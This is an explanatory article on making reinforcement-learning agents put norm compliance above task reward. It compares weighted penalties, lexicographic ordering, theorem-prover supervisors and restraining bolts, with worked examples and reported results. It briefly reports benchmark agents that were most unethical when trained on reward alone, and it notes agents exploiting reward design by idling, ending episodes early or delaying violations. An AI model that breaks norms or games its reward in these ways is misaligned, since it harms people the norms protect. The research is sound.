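# Giving norms priority over task reward in reinforcement learning

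## Norms and task reward as separate objectives

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and over many attempts settles on the behaviour that brings the most reward. Researchers have applied the method to video games, robots, water reservoirs and wind farms. Many places where such agents might work also have rules that are separate from the task. A delivery robot, for example, has to bring parcels to the door, but it should also keep off private property.

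A norm here is an obligation, prohibition or permission that the agent can violate but ought to respect. The task reward is the reward for the job the designers built the agent to do, apart from any norm. One family of methods scores the task and compliance with norms separately, then gives compliance priority. Researchers who use these methods disagree about how to give compliance priority and how much priority it should have.

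### Policies, values and discounting

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ that assigns a number to each such step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. For the delivery robot, a state might record where the robot is and whether it still has the parcel.

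A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that says which action, or which mix of actions, to take in each state. Training is a search for the policy with the highest value, where value means the expected total of reward from a given state onwards:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\gamma^3 r_3+\cdots\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that arrives $t$ steps from now, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that can happen when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the value. Discounting keeps the total finite when a task has no natural end, and it gives the agent an incentive to collect rewards sooner.

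The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Q-values are useful because an agent that has the right ones needs no model of its surroundings: in each state it takes the action with the highest number. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates them from experience. After each step it moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action:

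$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right)$$

### What a learner does with task reward alone

Suppose the delivery robot has three policies. It can stay at the depot, which violates no norm and earns a task reward of 0. It can take the long route by road, which also violates no norm and earns 5. Or it can cut across a forbidden lawn, which counts as one violation and earns 9. Each number is the total for the whole policy, and all outcomes are deterministic.

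A learner that has only the task reward compares 0, 5 and 9 and crosses the lawn, which earns 9. The prohibition cannot change this because the formula for value has no term for it. If the grass slowed the learner so much that crossing earned only 4, it would keep to the road, but only because the road earned more. Even with no tendency to break rules, the learner will break them wherever doing so earns more reward and it has learned this in training.

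Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, tested a separate reward for norm compliance in a small version of Pac-Man, on a grid of 5 by 3 squares with one ghost. Winning earns 500 points, and eating the ghost after a power pellet earns 200 more. Neufeld added a norm that forbids eating the ghost. A Q-learning agent trained only on the game score ate an average of 0.851 ghosts a game over 1,000 test games. Agents with a second reward, which punished each violation, ate 0.142. Their average score hardly fell (from 441.71 to 433.74), and they won more often (82.0% of games, up from 68.5%). When Neufeld then added an explicit permission to eat the ghost, the average returned to exactly 0.851, which is good evidence that the punishment had caused the drop. The punishment did not eliminate violations, though, and a grid of fifteen squares is a very easy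 environment to learn in.

Larger environments show the same pattern. MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark of text-based story games in which the agent picks its actions from a menu. Its annotations record game points separately from ethical violations. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes a violation as an action that breaks a deontological principle, a rule fixed beforehand about what one may not do. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), Pan and colleagues, who built the benchmark, found that reinforcement learners trained without ethical guardrails were the best at reaching their goals and also had the highest rate of unethical behaviour. Those agents are several years old, but the mechanism does not depend on a weak learner, and a better one finds rewarding violations sooner.

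### From one reward to a list of rewards

One way to make an agent follow norms is to add a penalty for violations to the reward and adjust it until the behaviour looks right. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe this as common practice but object to it. Engineers try a handful of reward functions and stop at the first acceptable result, which may be far from the best. They also have to guess at the reward values, because doubling the reward for an outcome does not double the outcome. This also leaves engineers to make trade-offs that should be someone else's decision, such as a government's in the case of a reservoir.

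They also object that a single reward makes an agent's decisions hard to explain. If a robot with a single reward smashes a vase, it can report only that swerving would have lowered its value by, say, 3.451. A robot with separate objectives could report that swerving would have raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. Anyone investigating the incident as a norm violation needs this information to tell whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or its designers gave the wrong relative weights to dogs and vases.

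Hayes and colleagues instead recommend the multi-objective MDP, which differs from an ordinary MDP only in that its reward is a list of numbers, $\mathbf{R}=(R_1,\dots,R_d)$, one for each objective. Each entry has its own value function, so the value of a policy, $\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$, is also a list. The simplest reward list for an agent under norms contains the task reward and a norm reward, which is −1 for each violation and 0 otherwise. $J(\pi)$ denotes the task value of a policy, and $N(\pi)$ denotes its violation count, the expected number of violations. The norm value is then $-N(\pi)$ as long as later violations are not discounted.

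Two single numbers always compare, while two lists may not. What remains is Pareto dominance. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi}\succ_{P}\mathbf{V}^{\pi'}\iff\left(\forall i:\,V_i^{\pi}\ge V_i^{\pi'}\right)\wedge\left(\exists i:\,V_i^{\pi}>V_i^{\pi'}\right)$$

The long route dominates staying at the depot because it has the same violation count and earns 5 more in reward. Neither the long route nor the lawn dominates the other, since the lawn is better on the task and worse on the norm. These two policies make up the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Splitting the reward exposes the conflict, but the designer still has to supply a rule for ranking the two policies.

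### Weighted sums and lexicographic order

Linear scalarization turns the list back into one number by adding up the objectives with fixed weights. With two objectives only the ratio of the weights matters, so the sum has a single free parameter, the penalty weight $w$:

$$J_w(\pi)=J(\pi)-w\,N(\pi)$$

A lexicographic order works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. With the norm on top, a policy $\pi$ ranks above $\pi'$ under this condition:

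$$N(\pi)<N(\pi')\quad\text{or}\quad\left(N(\pi)=N(\pi')\ \text{and}\ J(\pi)>J(\pi')\right)$$

Applied to the robot, the rules give different answers:

| Policy | Violations | Task reward | Score with penalty weight 1 | Lexicographic rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Long route | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Cross the lawn | 1 | 9 | 8 | 3 |

With a penalty weight of 1, the penalty is too small to keep the robot off the lawn, since crossing it scores 8 and the long route by road scores 5. A weight of 5 would keep the robot on the road, which would score 5 against 4 for the lawn. If the reward per parcel doubled, the same weight would fail, because the lawn would score 13 and the road 10. The weight needed therefore depends on the scale of the task reward, and finding the smallest sufficient weight is a separate problem. The policies that are best for at least one choice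 of weights form the convex hull. Here it contains the long route and the lawn, but not the depot, because no positive weights make the depot the best policy.

The lexicographic order ranks crossing the lawn last, however much reward the crossing earns. Staying at the depot and taking the long route tie on violations, so the task reward decides between them. The task remains as a lower-ranked objective because a robot with only the norm as its objective would have no reason to leave the depot. The long route is the norm-optimal policy because it does as well as possible on the norm and, among the policies that do so, best on the task. Neufeld and others call such a policy "ethical-optimal". *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017) classes the lexicographic order as a refinement of Pareto dominance, meaning that it agrees with dominance wherever dominance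 ranks one policy above another and also ranks policies that dominance leaves unranked.

For any number of objectives, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define the order as a series of filters. Let $\Pi_0$ be the set of all policies and $J_i$ the value on objective $i$, with the most important objective first. Each filter keeps the policies that come close enough to the best remaining value:

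$$\Pi_i=\left\{\pi\in\Pi_{i-1}:\ \max_{\pi'\in\Pi_{i-1}}J_i(\pi')-J_i(\pi)\le\varepsilon_i\right\}$$

The slack $\varepsilon_i$ is the amount by which a higher objective may fall short of its best value to help a lower one. If every slack is zero, the ranking is strict. For the robot, $J_1=-N$ and $J_2=J$. The norm filter removes the lawn, and the task filter removes the depot.

Skalse and colleagues also distinguish this approach from a more familiar one, in which the agent maximises one reward subject to a fixed limit on another. Setting the limit requires knowing beforehand how much safety the environment allows. If the limit is too tight, no policy can meet it, and if it is too loose, the agent may commit as many violations as it allows to earn more task reward. A lexicographic learner doesn't need a preset limit because it looks for the lowest violation count it can reach.

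### How common the design is

In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) systematically reviewed work on ethical behaviour in reinforcement learners. Their keyword search of seven databases returned 605 results from before 4 January 2024. They kept 62 papers according to their introduction, but 48 according to their account of the selection. Their tables show that researchers most often change the learner's reward function, in 22 papers, compared with 8 for the policy. Thirteen papers use multi-objective reinforcement learning, 14 use ordinary single-reward algorithms, 7 learn a reward from demonstrations, and 3 use constrained or safe reinforcement learning. Some papers appear under more than one heading.

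By that count, a sizeable minority of the work uses separate rewards, though the reviewers see them as one of the main trends and head a paragraph "Ethical RL is Multi-Objective RL". They advise researchers to treat it as established that these techniques can produce much ethical behaviour, and to work instead on how to represent ethics in the objectives. The evidence in the field is weaker than this advice suggests. Vishwanath and colleagues report that research teams share very few test environments and generally compare their methods with agents that have no ethics, seldom with a rival method. The Pac-Man figures of 0.851 and 0.142 come from such a comparison, which can show that a norm reward has an effect but not which way of giving the norm priority works best.

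Since the review, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, have trained an agent with separate objectives for safety, achievement (the agent's own task) and comfort. The agent learned different behaviour depending on how they ranked the three.

### Three views of priority

Some researchers who keep the rewards separate think the ranking should be strict and the learning algorithm should enforce it directly. Skalse and colleagues argue for this using Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, some of which take absolute priority over others. They say there is generally no straightforward way to write a single reward for such a list that never gives the agent an incentive to put a lesser law first. Others think one reward is enough if the penalty is provably large enough. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement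 Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021) starts with a robot that has to buy an object and must never steal it, and contains a proof that, if full compliance is possible, some finite weight makes every optimal policy norm-optimal. Standard algorithms can then do the learning. A third view is that priority should be softer, through either slack or a threshold above which further improvement in the norm objective is ignored, so that the agent does not give up the whole task for a tiny gain in compliance. Among the robot's three policies, a slack of half a violation still leads to the long route, while a slack of one full violation makes crossing the lawn acceptable again. With no risk in the example, a strict ranking, a weight of 5 and a slack of one half all lead to the same route, but the differences between them become serious once every route carries some chance of a violation.

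## Counting and weighting norm violations

A norm reward of −1 for each violation works only if the designer has defined what counts as a violation. A map shows the delivery robot where the lawn is, but the designer still has to decide whether five steps on the grass are one violation or five, and whether trespassing is as bad as blocking a wheelchair ramp. Some norms also depend on the past, such as a duty to return a key by six o'clock, while the reward in an MDP depends only on the present step. Researchers have built several systems that handle these issues differently, so an agent that minimizes violations behaves differently under each.

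### Automata and weighted costs

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) simulated a vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a human. They wrote its norms in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of states with operators such as "always" and "until", and gave each norm a weight. The last column of the table shows the total discounted penalty for violating each norm at every step forever. This is the norm's weight divided by 1 − 0.99, where 0.99 is the paper's discount factor.

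| Norm | Weight | Cost of violating it forever |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 | 100 |
| Do not talk to humans while they are speaking | 5 | 500 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 | 20,000 |
| Do not injure humans or allow them to be injured | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |

Software turns each formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that updates at each time step according to what is true in the world. The automaton's state records the part of the past that matters to the norm. Combining the automata's states with the robot's own gives a larger MDP in which the present state again contains all the relevant information.

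Earlier work with such automata looked for the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. That fails here, because the human keeps making messes. The probability that all rooms are always clean is zero whatever the robot does, so every policy ties. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead let the robot suspend norms. At each step it chooses an ordinary action and also, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. The automaton of a suspended norm stays in its present state, as if the step had not happened, and the robot incurs the norm's weight as a cost:

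$$\text{Viol}=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\sum_{i}w_i\,x_{i,t}$$

Here $x_{i,t}$ is 1 if the robot suspends norm $i$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. A planner finds the actions with the lowest expected cost, and a second algorithm can then maximise task reward among those actions. The design therefore weighs norms against one another but ranks all of them above the task.

In one scenario, vacuuming a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle evaporates within three steps. Waiting suspends the cleaning duty for those steps, for a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. The penalty for vacuuming is 200, so the robot waits. In another scenario, broken glass injures the human on each visit to the room, and the human changes rooms with probability 0.125 per step. Leaving the glass for one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage.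 In the last scenario, the robot can warn the human, who may be on the phone. The expected penalty for interrupting a call is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, and the penalty for leaving the glass forever is 100. The total of 103.96 is below the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot warns the human and never cleans up the glass.

This last decision depends on the discount factor as well as the weights. With a factor of 0.995, a floor that stays dirty forever would add a penalty of 200, the total would be 203.98, and the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself.

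A weighted sum also differs from a ranking of norms, which Kasenberg and Scheutz leave for future work. A certain, immediate injury adds 40,000 to the sum, while violating the other three norms at every step forever adds 20,600. When an injury is certain and immediate, these weights therefore give the same answer as a strict ranking with injuries on top. But a 10% chance of an immediate injury adds only 4,000, and the robot would accept that risk to avoid 23 steps of damage to itself. The strict ranking would never allow this.

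The method has two practical limits. The planner needs the transition probabilities in advance, so the robot does not learn by trial and error. The time and memory it requires also grow exponentially with the number of norms.

### Punishment from a theorem prover

Kasenberg and Scheutz wrote each norm directly as a formula about the robot's surroundings. Laws and moral rules are often more abstract and have exceptions. Neufeld gives the example of a traffic rule that forbids proceeding at a red light but permits a right turn if it is safe. To apply this rule, a program has to encode that turning right counts as proceeding, that the permission overrides the prohibition, and what counts as safe.

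Neufeld's Pac-Man agent, which learned to leave the ghost alone, got its punishments from a separate program called the normative supervisor. The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligation in which a rule can give way to an exception or to a stronger rule. During training it works as follows:

1. It lists the facts of the current state, such as where the ghost is and whether Pac-Man can eat it.
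2. It combines these facts with the norms. The only obligation is that Pac-Man must be benevolent. Other rules state that eating a person is not benevolent, that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, and that moving into a scared ghost's square counts as eating it.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out what follows. If it can prove that the chosen action is forbidden, the norm reward for that step is a fixed negative number $p$. Otherwise the norm reward is 0.

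The agent can use ordinary Q-learning, with one Q-value for the task and one for the norm.

Neufeld claims that the method works whatever the size of the punishment. The proof compares two punishments, $p$ and $q$. Since the norm reward is either 0 or the fixed punishment, replacing $q$ with $p$ multiplies the norm value of every policy by the same positive number:

$$V_p^{\pi}(s)=\frac{p}{q}\,V_q^{\pi}(s)$$

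Changing the size of the punishment for violating a norm multiplies every policy's value on that norm by the same positive number. The same policies still do best on the norm, so the size of the punishment does not matter for an agent that ranks the norm first.

Under linear scalarization, the size of the punishment still matters because the agent adds the norm value to the task value. A punishment of 1 was therefore too small to keep the delivery robot off the lawn. Neufeld fixes the punishment at −1 and relies on the earlier proof that some sufficient penalty weight exists, so the weight has to be large enough rather than the punishment.

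Neufeld tested both linear scalarization and thresholded Q-learning, with the threshold for the norm value set at 0. The norm value can never exceed 0, so the thresholded method became a strict ranking. In the small maze, the two agents learned the same policy, both with the prohibition and with the permission that cancelled it, so that test gives no reason to choose one method over the other.

Neufeld also ran the supervisor during the test games, where it blocked forbidden actions before the agents took them. With blocking, the norm-trained agents ate 0.001 ghosts a game, down from 0.142, and won 86.3% of games. Blocking also stopped an agent trained only on the game score from eating ghosts, but that agent, which had never learned to plan around the prohibition, won 46.6% of games, and its average score fell by 94%, to 25.22.

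The two methods behaved differently in a larger maze with two ghosts. A table of Q-values would be too big for this maze, so Neufeld estimated them from a few features of the state, such as how many ghosts are nearby. The scalarized agent ate an average of 0.019 blue and 0.015 orange ghosts a game, compared with 0.823 and 0.846 for an agent trained only on the score. Its average score was also lower, at 1228.40 against 1545.91. The ranking agent stayed where it started, because it had no chance of violating the norm there and no number of points could make up for even a small expected violation.

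In the larger maze, the effect of the norm reward also depended on what the agent could perceive. When Neufeld permitted eating only blue ghosts, the scalarized agent still avoided both blue and orange ones, because its features did not distinguish them. With a separate feature for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ghosts per game.

### Why punish violations instead of rewarding compliance

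A designer could also reward the agent for following the norm. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), an authority writes temporal logic formulas about the agent's behaviour and attaches a reward to each, which the agent earns when it satisfies the formula. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024), the formulas instead describe violations, and the agent loses reward when it satisfies one.

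Rewarding compliance can lead to different behavior than penalizing violations. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for every step without a violation, and an episode (one run of the task) lasts $T$ steps, of which $N$ contain a violation. Without discounting, its total reward is $T-N$, the same as if it lost 1 for each step with a violation and gained 1 for every step. The gain per step makes no difference if all episodes have the same length, but it gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode if it can influence the length.

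Suppose the delivery robot's long route takes 10 steps and ends the episode, while a robot that stays at the depot runs until a limit of 100 steps. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for each compliant step, the long route is worth 5 + 10 = 15 and staying at the depot is worth 100. If it is instead punished for violations, the long route is worth 5 and staying at the depot is worth 0. Rewarding compliance is especially unsuitable for conditional norms, because the agent gets the reward even when the norm never came into force.

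Punishment does not remove every reason to stand still, as Pac-Man in the larger maze shows. It can also create the opposite incentive, because an agent that accumulates violations at every step can lower its count by ending the episode early, if it is able to.

### How a normative restraining bolt works

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) revises the construction. It starts from the fact that temporal logic has no formula for "this ought to happen" but can describe the circumstances in which an agent has violated an obligation. In the table below, $\beta$ is the condition that triggers the norm, $\alpha$ is what the norm requires and $\delta$ is the deadline. The symbol $\Diamond$ means "at some point" and $\mathsf{U}$ means "until". The examples are for the delivery robot.

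| Type of norm | Example | Violation | How it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies at a single moment | When near a child, drive slowly | $\Diamond(\beta\wedge\neg\alpha)$ | Once for each step of driving fast near a child |
| Maintain until a deadline | After pickup, keep the lid shut until delivery | $\Diamond(\beta\wedge(\neg\delta\,\mathsf{U}\,\neg\alpha))$ | Once for each step with the lid open |
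| Achieve before a deadline | After borrowing a key, return it by six | $\Diamond(\beta\wedge(\neg\alpha\,\mathsf{U}\,\delta))$ | Once for each missed deadline |

Software turns each formula into an automaton with final states that stand for a violation. As in the vacuum-cleaner study, the agent's new state consists of its old state and the states of all the automata. Whenever a step would take automaton $i$ into a final state, the agent loses $r_i$:

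$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)-\sum_{i}r_i\,R_{\varphi_i}(s,a)$$

Here $R_{\varphi_i}$ is 1 on a step that completes a violation of norm $i$ and 0 on every other step, and $s$ includes the automata's states.

The construction includes a reset rule because an automaton that stayed in its final state could not record separate violations properly. For a duty to maintain something, the automaton stays in the state it was in before the violation, so a lid that is still open at the next step counts as another violation. For the other two types, the automaton returns to its starting state, so a missed deadline for returning a key counts once, however late the key is returned.

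The bolt works with ordinary Q-learning and needs no transition probabilities. Robohub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* explains a weakness of the original version, which is that designers had to find the size of each $r_i$ by trial and error. The version in the 2025 paper, called ordered restraining bolts, calculates the penalties from a ranking of the norms by priority.

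That paper also proves what an agent achieves if it does as well as possible on every norm. Let $C_i^{\pi}(s)$ be the expected discounted number of violations of norm $i$ when the agent starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$:

$$C_i^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_{\varphi_i}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The norm reward is $-R_{\varphi_i}$, so the norm value of a policy is $-C_i^{\pi}(s)$. Neufeld and colleagues define a policy $\pi^*$ as maximally compliant if it has the highest possible norm value for every norm from every state. The theorem states that such a policy minimises the discounted violation count of each norm. The proof takes the minus sign out of the expectation:

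$$-C_i^{\pi^*}(s)=\max_{\pi}\left(-C_i^{\pi}(s)\right)=-\min_{\pi}C_i^{\pi}(s)$$

Hence $C_i^{\pi^*}(s)=\min_{\pi}C_i^{\pi}(s)$.

The result is limited and follows almost directly from the definitions. A maximally compliant policy need not exist. Neufeld and colleagues prove that one does if every state has an action that is best for all the norms at once, which rules out dilemmas. The definition also excludes the task, so a robot that never leaves the depot can be maximally compliant. The theorem does not guarantee that a particular set of penalties will produce a maximally compliant policy, and they expect that a penalty slightly above 1 will usually be too small.

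### Counting several violations in one action

Neufeld's supervisor gives the same punishment whether an action violates one obligation or three. This is a problem for contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when the agent violates another obligation. A standard example is "you should not murder" and "if you murder, you should murder gently". A gentle murder violates only the first obligation and a brutal murder violates both, but the supervisor punishes them equally.

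Schiehl (2023), in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the fixed punishment with a count:

$$R_{\mathcal N}(s,a)=-\left|\text{viol}(s,a)\right|$$

The set $\text{viol}(s,a)$ contains every obligation that the agent violates by taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agents prioritize minimizing the number of obligations in this set over maximizing the game score. They use the algorithms of Skalse and colleagues, which filter actions in each state and allow a small tolerance. One agent stores its Q-values in a table, and the other estimates them with a neural network.

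Schiehl used Neufeld's small Pac-Man maze for the main test. He trained five copies of each agent for 19,000 games and tested each copy over 1,000. The results are averages over the five copies:

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, score only | 81.84% | 525.70 | 586.2 |
| Neural network, score only | 94.50% | 734.62 | 993.2 |
| Table, norm ranked first | 95.46% | 556.00 | 37.4 |
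| Neural network, norm ranked first | 94.98% | 545.49 | 1.2 |

Four of the five norm-trained networks ate no ghosts, and the fifth ate six. This is a much better record than Neufeld's agents had without blocking, but we can learn little from it about counting, because the small maze has only one obligation. The count can only be 0 or 1, so the new reward is the same as a fixed punishment of 1. After 9,000 training games, the same number Neufeld used, the agent with a table ate 118 ghosts and Neufeld's ate 142. The network ate none, so most of the improvement seems to come from the network.

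The tabular agents are also hard to compare with each other. The norm-trained agent won more often than the score-only agent, but it also had a discount factor of 0.99 rather than 0.8, which could explain much of the gap. A win worth 500 points that is 20 steps away adds about 409 points to the value of an action at 0.99, compared with about 6 at 0.8. Schiehl attributes the higher win rate to the norm-trained agent's avoidance of ghosts.

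Schiehl did test the count in a separate maze, which has no food, so Pac-Man cannot win, and has a ghost on either side of him. The first norm forbids eating ghosts, and a contrary-to-duty norm requires Pac-Man to eat the orange ghost if he eats one at all. With all its actions available, the tabular agent stayed put in every test game and lost without a violation. When Schiehl forced it to move east or west, it always moved towards the orange ghost, which meant one violation instead of two. A fixed punishment would have been the same for one violation or two, so the norms would have given the agent no reason to prefer either ghost.

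The norm-trained network failed in the full-size maze, which has 97 food pellets and two ghosts. It won 3.0% of its test games and ate 1,188 ghosts in 1,000 games, while the network trained only on the score won 17.1% and ate 1,080. Schiehl points to the network design and training settings, of which he could try only a few. One suspect setting is the tolerance on the norm objective, which rose from 0.1 to 1 during training, according to the thesis. A tolerance of 1 allows an action that adds a whole expected violation. But the same setting did no visible harm in the small maze, so it can't be the full explanation.

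Another limitation Schiehl names is that every violated norm adds the same amount, so two trivial violations outweigh one grave one. Weighting the norms, as Kasenberg and Scheutz do, would fix this, but it requires choosing the weights.

### Events, time steps and probabilities

Whether a norm counts per event or per time step can change an agent's behaviour even when the penalty weight stays the same. Suppose the delivery robot takes five steps to cross the lawn and the penalty weight is 3. If the norm forbids driving onto the lawn, the crossing is one violation and scores 9 − 3 = 6, which is higher than the road's 5. If the norm forbids being on the lawn, the crossing is five violations and scores 9 − 15 = −6, so the road scores higher.

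A strict ranking would choose the road under either rule, since the road has no violations. The rule can affect the choice once every route has violations. If one route crosses one lawn in five steps and another crosses two lawns in one step each, counting events favours the first and counting steps favours the second.

Counting violations by event gives a robot already on the grass no reason to hurry off it. Counting them by time step makes the total depend on how finely the designer divides time, so a robot that chooses an action ten times a second collects twice as many violations as one that chooses five times a second, for the same time on the grass.

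An expected count also differs from the chance of any violation at all. If one policy has a 10% chance of five violations and another has a 40% chance of one, the expected counts are 0.5 and 0.4. An agent that minimises the expected count therefore takes the second policy, while one that minimises the chance of any violation takes the first. The chance of at least one violation can never exceed the expected count, so an agent that gets its undiscounted expected count down to 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of violating the norm. A high expected count doesn't show that a violation is likely, since it may come from many small risks or from a small chance of many violations.

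Counting violations gives the agent a reason to avoid the next violation even after it has committed one. The chance of any violation may seem a more natural measure for a norm that nobody should ever violate, but it gives no such reason, because after the first violation it is 1 under every policy. For the vacuum-cleaning robot, it was 1 under every policy from the start.

### Discounting future violations

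The theorem about maximally compliant policies concerns the discounted count, which can favour a policy with more violations. Suppose the delivery robot has to choose between one violation now and two violations 22 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later violations count as $2\times0.9^{22}\approx0.20$, while the immediate one counts as 1, so the robot chooses the two later violations. It would also choose ten later violations, which count as about 0.98.

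With a discount factor of 0.99, the two later violations count as about 1.60, so the robot accepts the single violation now. Two violations count less than one immediate violation if they are at least 7 steps away with a factor of 0.9, or at least 69 steps away with a factor of 0.99.

Discounting also gives the agent a reason to delay violations. Putting off an unavoidable violation for 22 steps cuts its penalty to about a tenth, even if the delay helps nobody. Discounting also changes what the learned values mean. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes Neufeld's norm Q-value as a tally in which −n stands for n violations. With discounting, a value of −0.2 could mean a 20% chance of a violation now or two certain violations 22 steps away.

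If some policy is certain to avoid all violations, discounting doesn't change which policies minimize them. A discounted sum of violations is zero only if there are none, so the same policies bring both the discounted and the plain count to zero. Different policies can minimize the two counts when chance or a conflict between norms makes some violations unavoidable. Those cases led Kasenberg and Scheutz to use a cost.

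Kasenberg and Scheutz discount future violations because the total cost of a robot that runs forever could otherwise be infinite, though they call it debatable whether later violations should count for less. They consider two alternatives. The planner could look only a fixed number of steps ahead, but it would then ignore violations beyond that point. It could instead minimise the average cost per step over an endless run, but a temporary violation would then have no effect, because its share of the average shrinks to zero.

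Many tasks end, and for those the designer can leave violations undiscounted. (Even then, whether an agent ought to commit one violation to prevent two remains a moral question.) The task reward can keep a lower discount factor so that the robot doesn't dawdle, since the general learning rule Schiehl sets out has a separate factor for each objective. This isn't possible when the objectives are added into a single reward, because an ordinary MDP has only one discount factor.

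## Ranking norms strictly above the task

Keeping the objectives separate also lets the designer rank the norm strictly above the task. The designer then needs no penalty weight, because the task reward only matters when policies tie on violations.

### The case for a strict ranking

A penalty weight sets how much extra task reward outweighs a violation. With a weight of 5, the delivery robot will cross the lawn whenever doing so brings over 5 points more task reward than taking the road. Supporters of strict ranking would rather not choose such a threshold. They only have to judge that the norm matters more than the task, and that judgement still holds if the company doubles the reward per parcel.

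A strict ranking also ensures that no amount of task reward can outweigh a norm violation. Benoît Alcaraz makes this argument in his doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. If the task reward has no upper limit, some reward will always be large enough to outweigh a fixed penalty. He also considers multiplying the task reward by zero when the agent violates a norm, but this would raise a reward of −3 to 0, and a second violation would have no further effect. Multiplying by a fraction such as 0.1 makes the second violation count, but a high enough reward can still outweigh the reduction. A strict ranking avoids these problems because the agent never combines the task reward with the penalty. The argument is weaker when the task reward has a known limit, since some finite penalty may then be large enough.

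The designer also does not need to know in advance how much compliance is possible. In their experiments, Skalse and colleagues had to give one rival method a maximum expected cost for each of three environments (10, 5 and 1), while the ranked learners were trained to minimize the cost without a set limit. Skalse and colleagues also suggest using lower-ranked rewards to guide learning, since a lower-ranked reward should not make the agent do worse on a higher one.

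Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) make a more general argument for separate objectives in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*. They found that the ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks they examined for constraining AI systems all require a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) later disputed the assumption, in a paper by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, that reward can be a single number. Both arguments support keeping rewards separate, but a strict ranking is only one way to use them.

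### How lexicographic Q-learning works

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári studied lexicographic ranking in reinforcement learning in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998). Skalse and colleagues generalised their algorithm and added a proof that it converges. The learner keeps a separate set of Q-values for each objective, with $Q_1$ for the most important. In each state $s$ it does the following:

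1. It starts with the set of all available actions, $A_0(s)$.
2. It finds the action in this set with the highest $Q_1$ and removes every action that falls short of it by more than a small tolerance $\tau$.
3. It filters the remaining actions in the same way with $Q_2$, and so on down the list.
4. It takes one of the actions that survive every filter. With a small probability it takes a random action instead, so that it keeps exploring.
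5. It updates the Q-value of that action for every objective.

In symbols, the filter for objective $i$ is

$$A_i(s)=\left\{a\in A_{i-1}(s):\ Q_i(s,a)\ge\max_{a'\in A_{i-1}(s)}Q_i(s,a')-\tau\right\}$$

Alcaraz gives the example of a self-driving taxi that has a passenger to pick up. Stopping on the road is worth 100 points and driving on at 70 km/h is worth 80, but each violates a norm. Driving at 50 km/h is worth 60 and driving at 30 km/h is worth 40, and neither violates a norm. The norm filter removes the two actions with the highest task values, and the task filter then selects driving at 50 km/h.

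The tolerance is necessary because Q-values are estimates. Two routes that both avoid violations might have estimated norm values of −0.001 and −0.002 halfway through training. With no tolerance, the norm filter would remove the second route because of noise, and the task reward would not affect the choice. The 1998 algorithm is the special case in which the tolerance is zero.

The update differs from ordinary Q-learning in one respect. When the learner estimates what it can earn from the next state $s'$, it considers only the actions there that survive the filters for all higher objectives:

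$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\left(r_i+\gamma_i\max_{a'\in A_{i-1}(s')}Q_i(s',a')\right)$$

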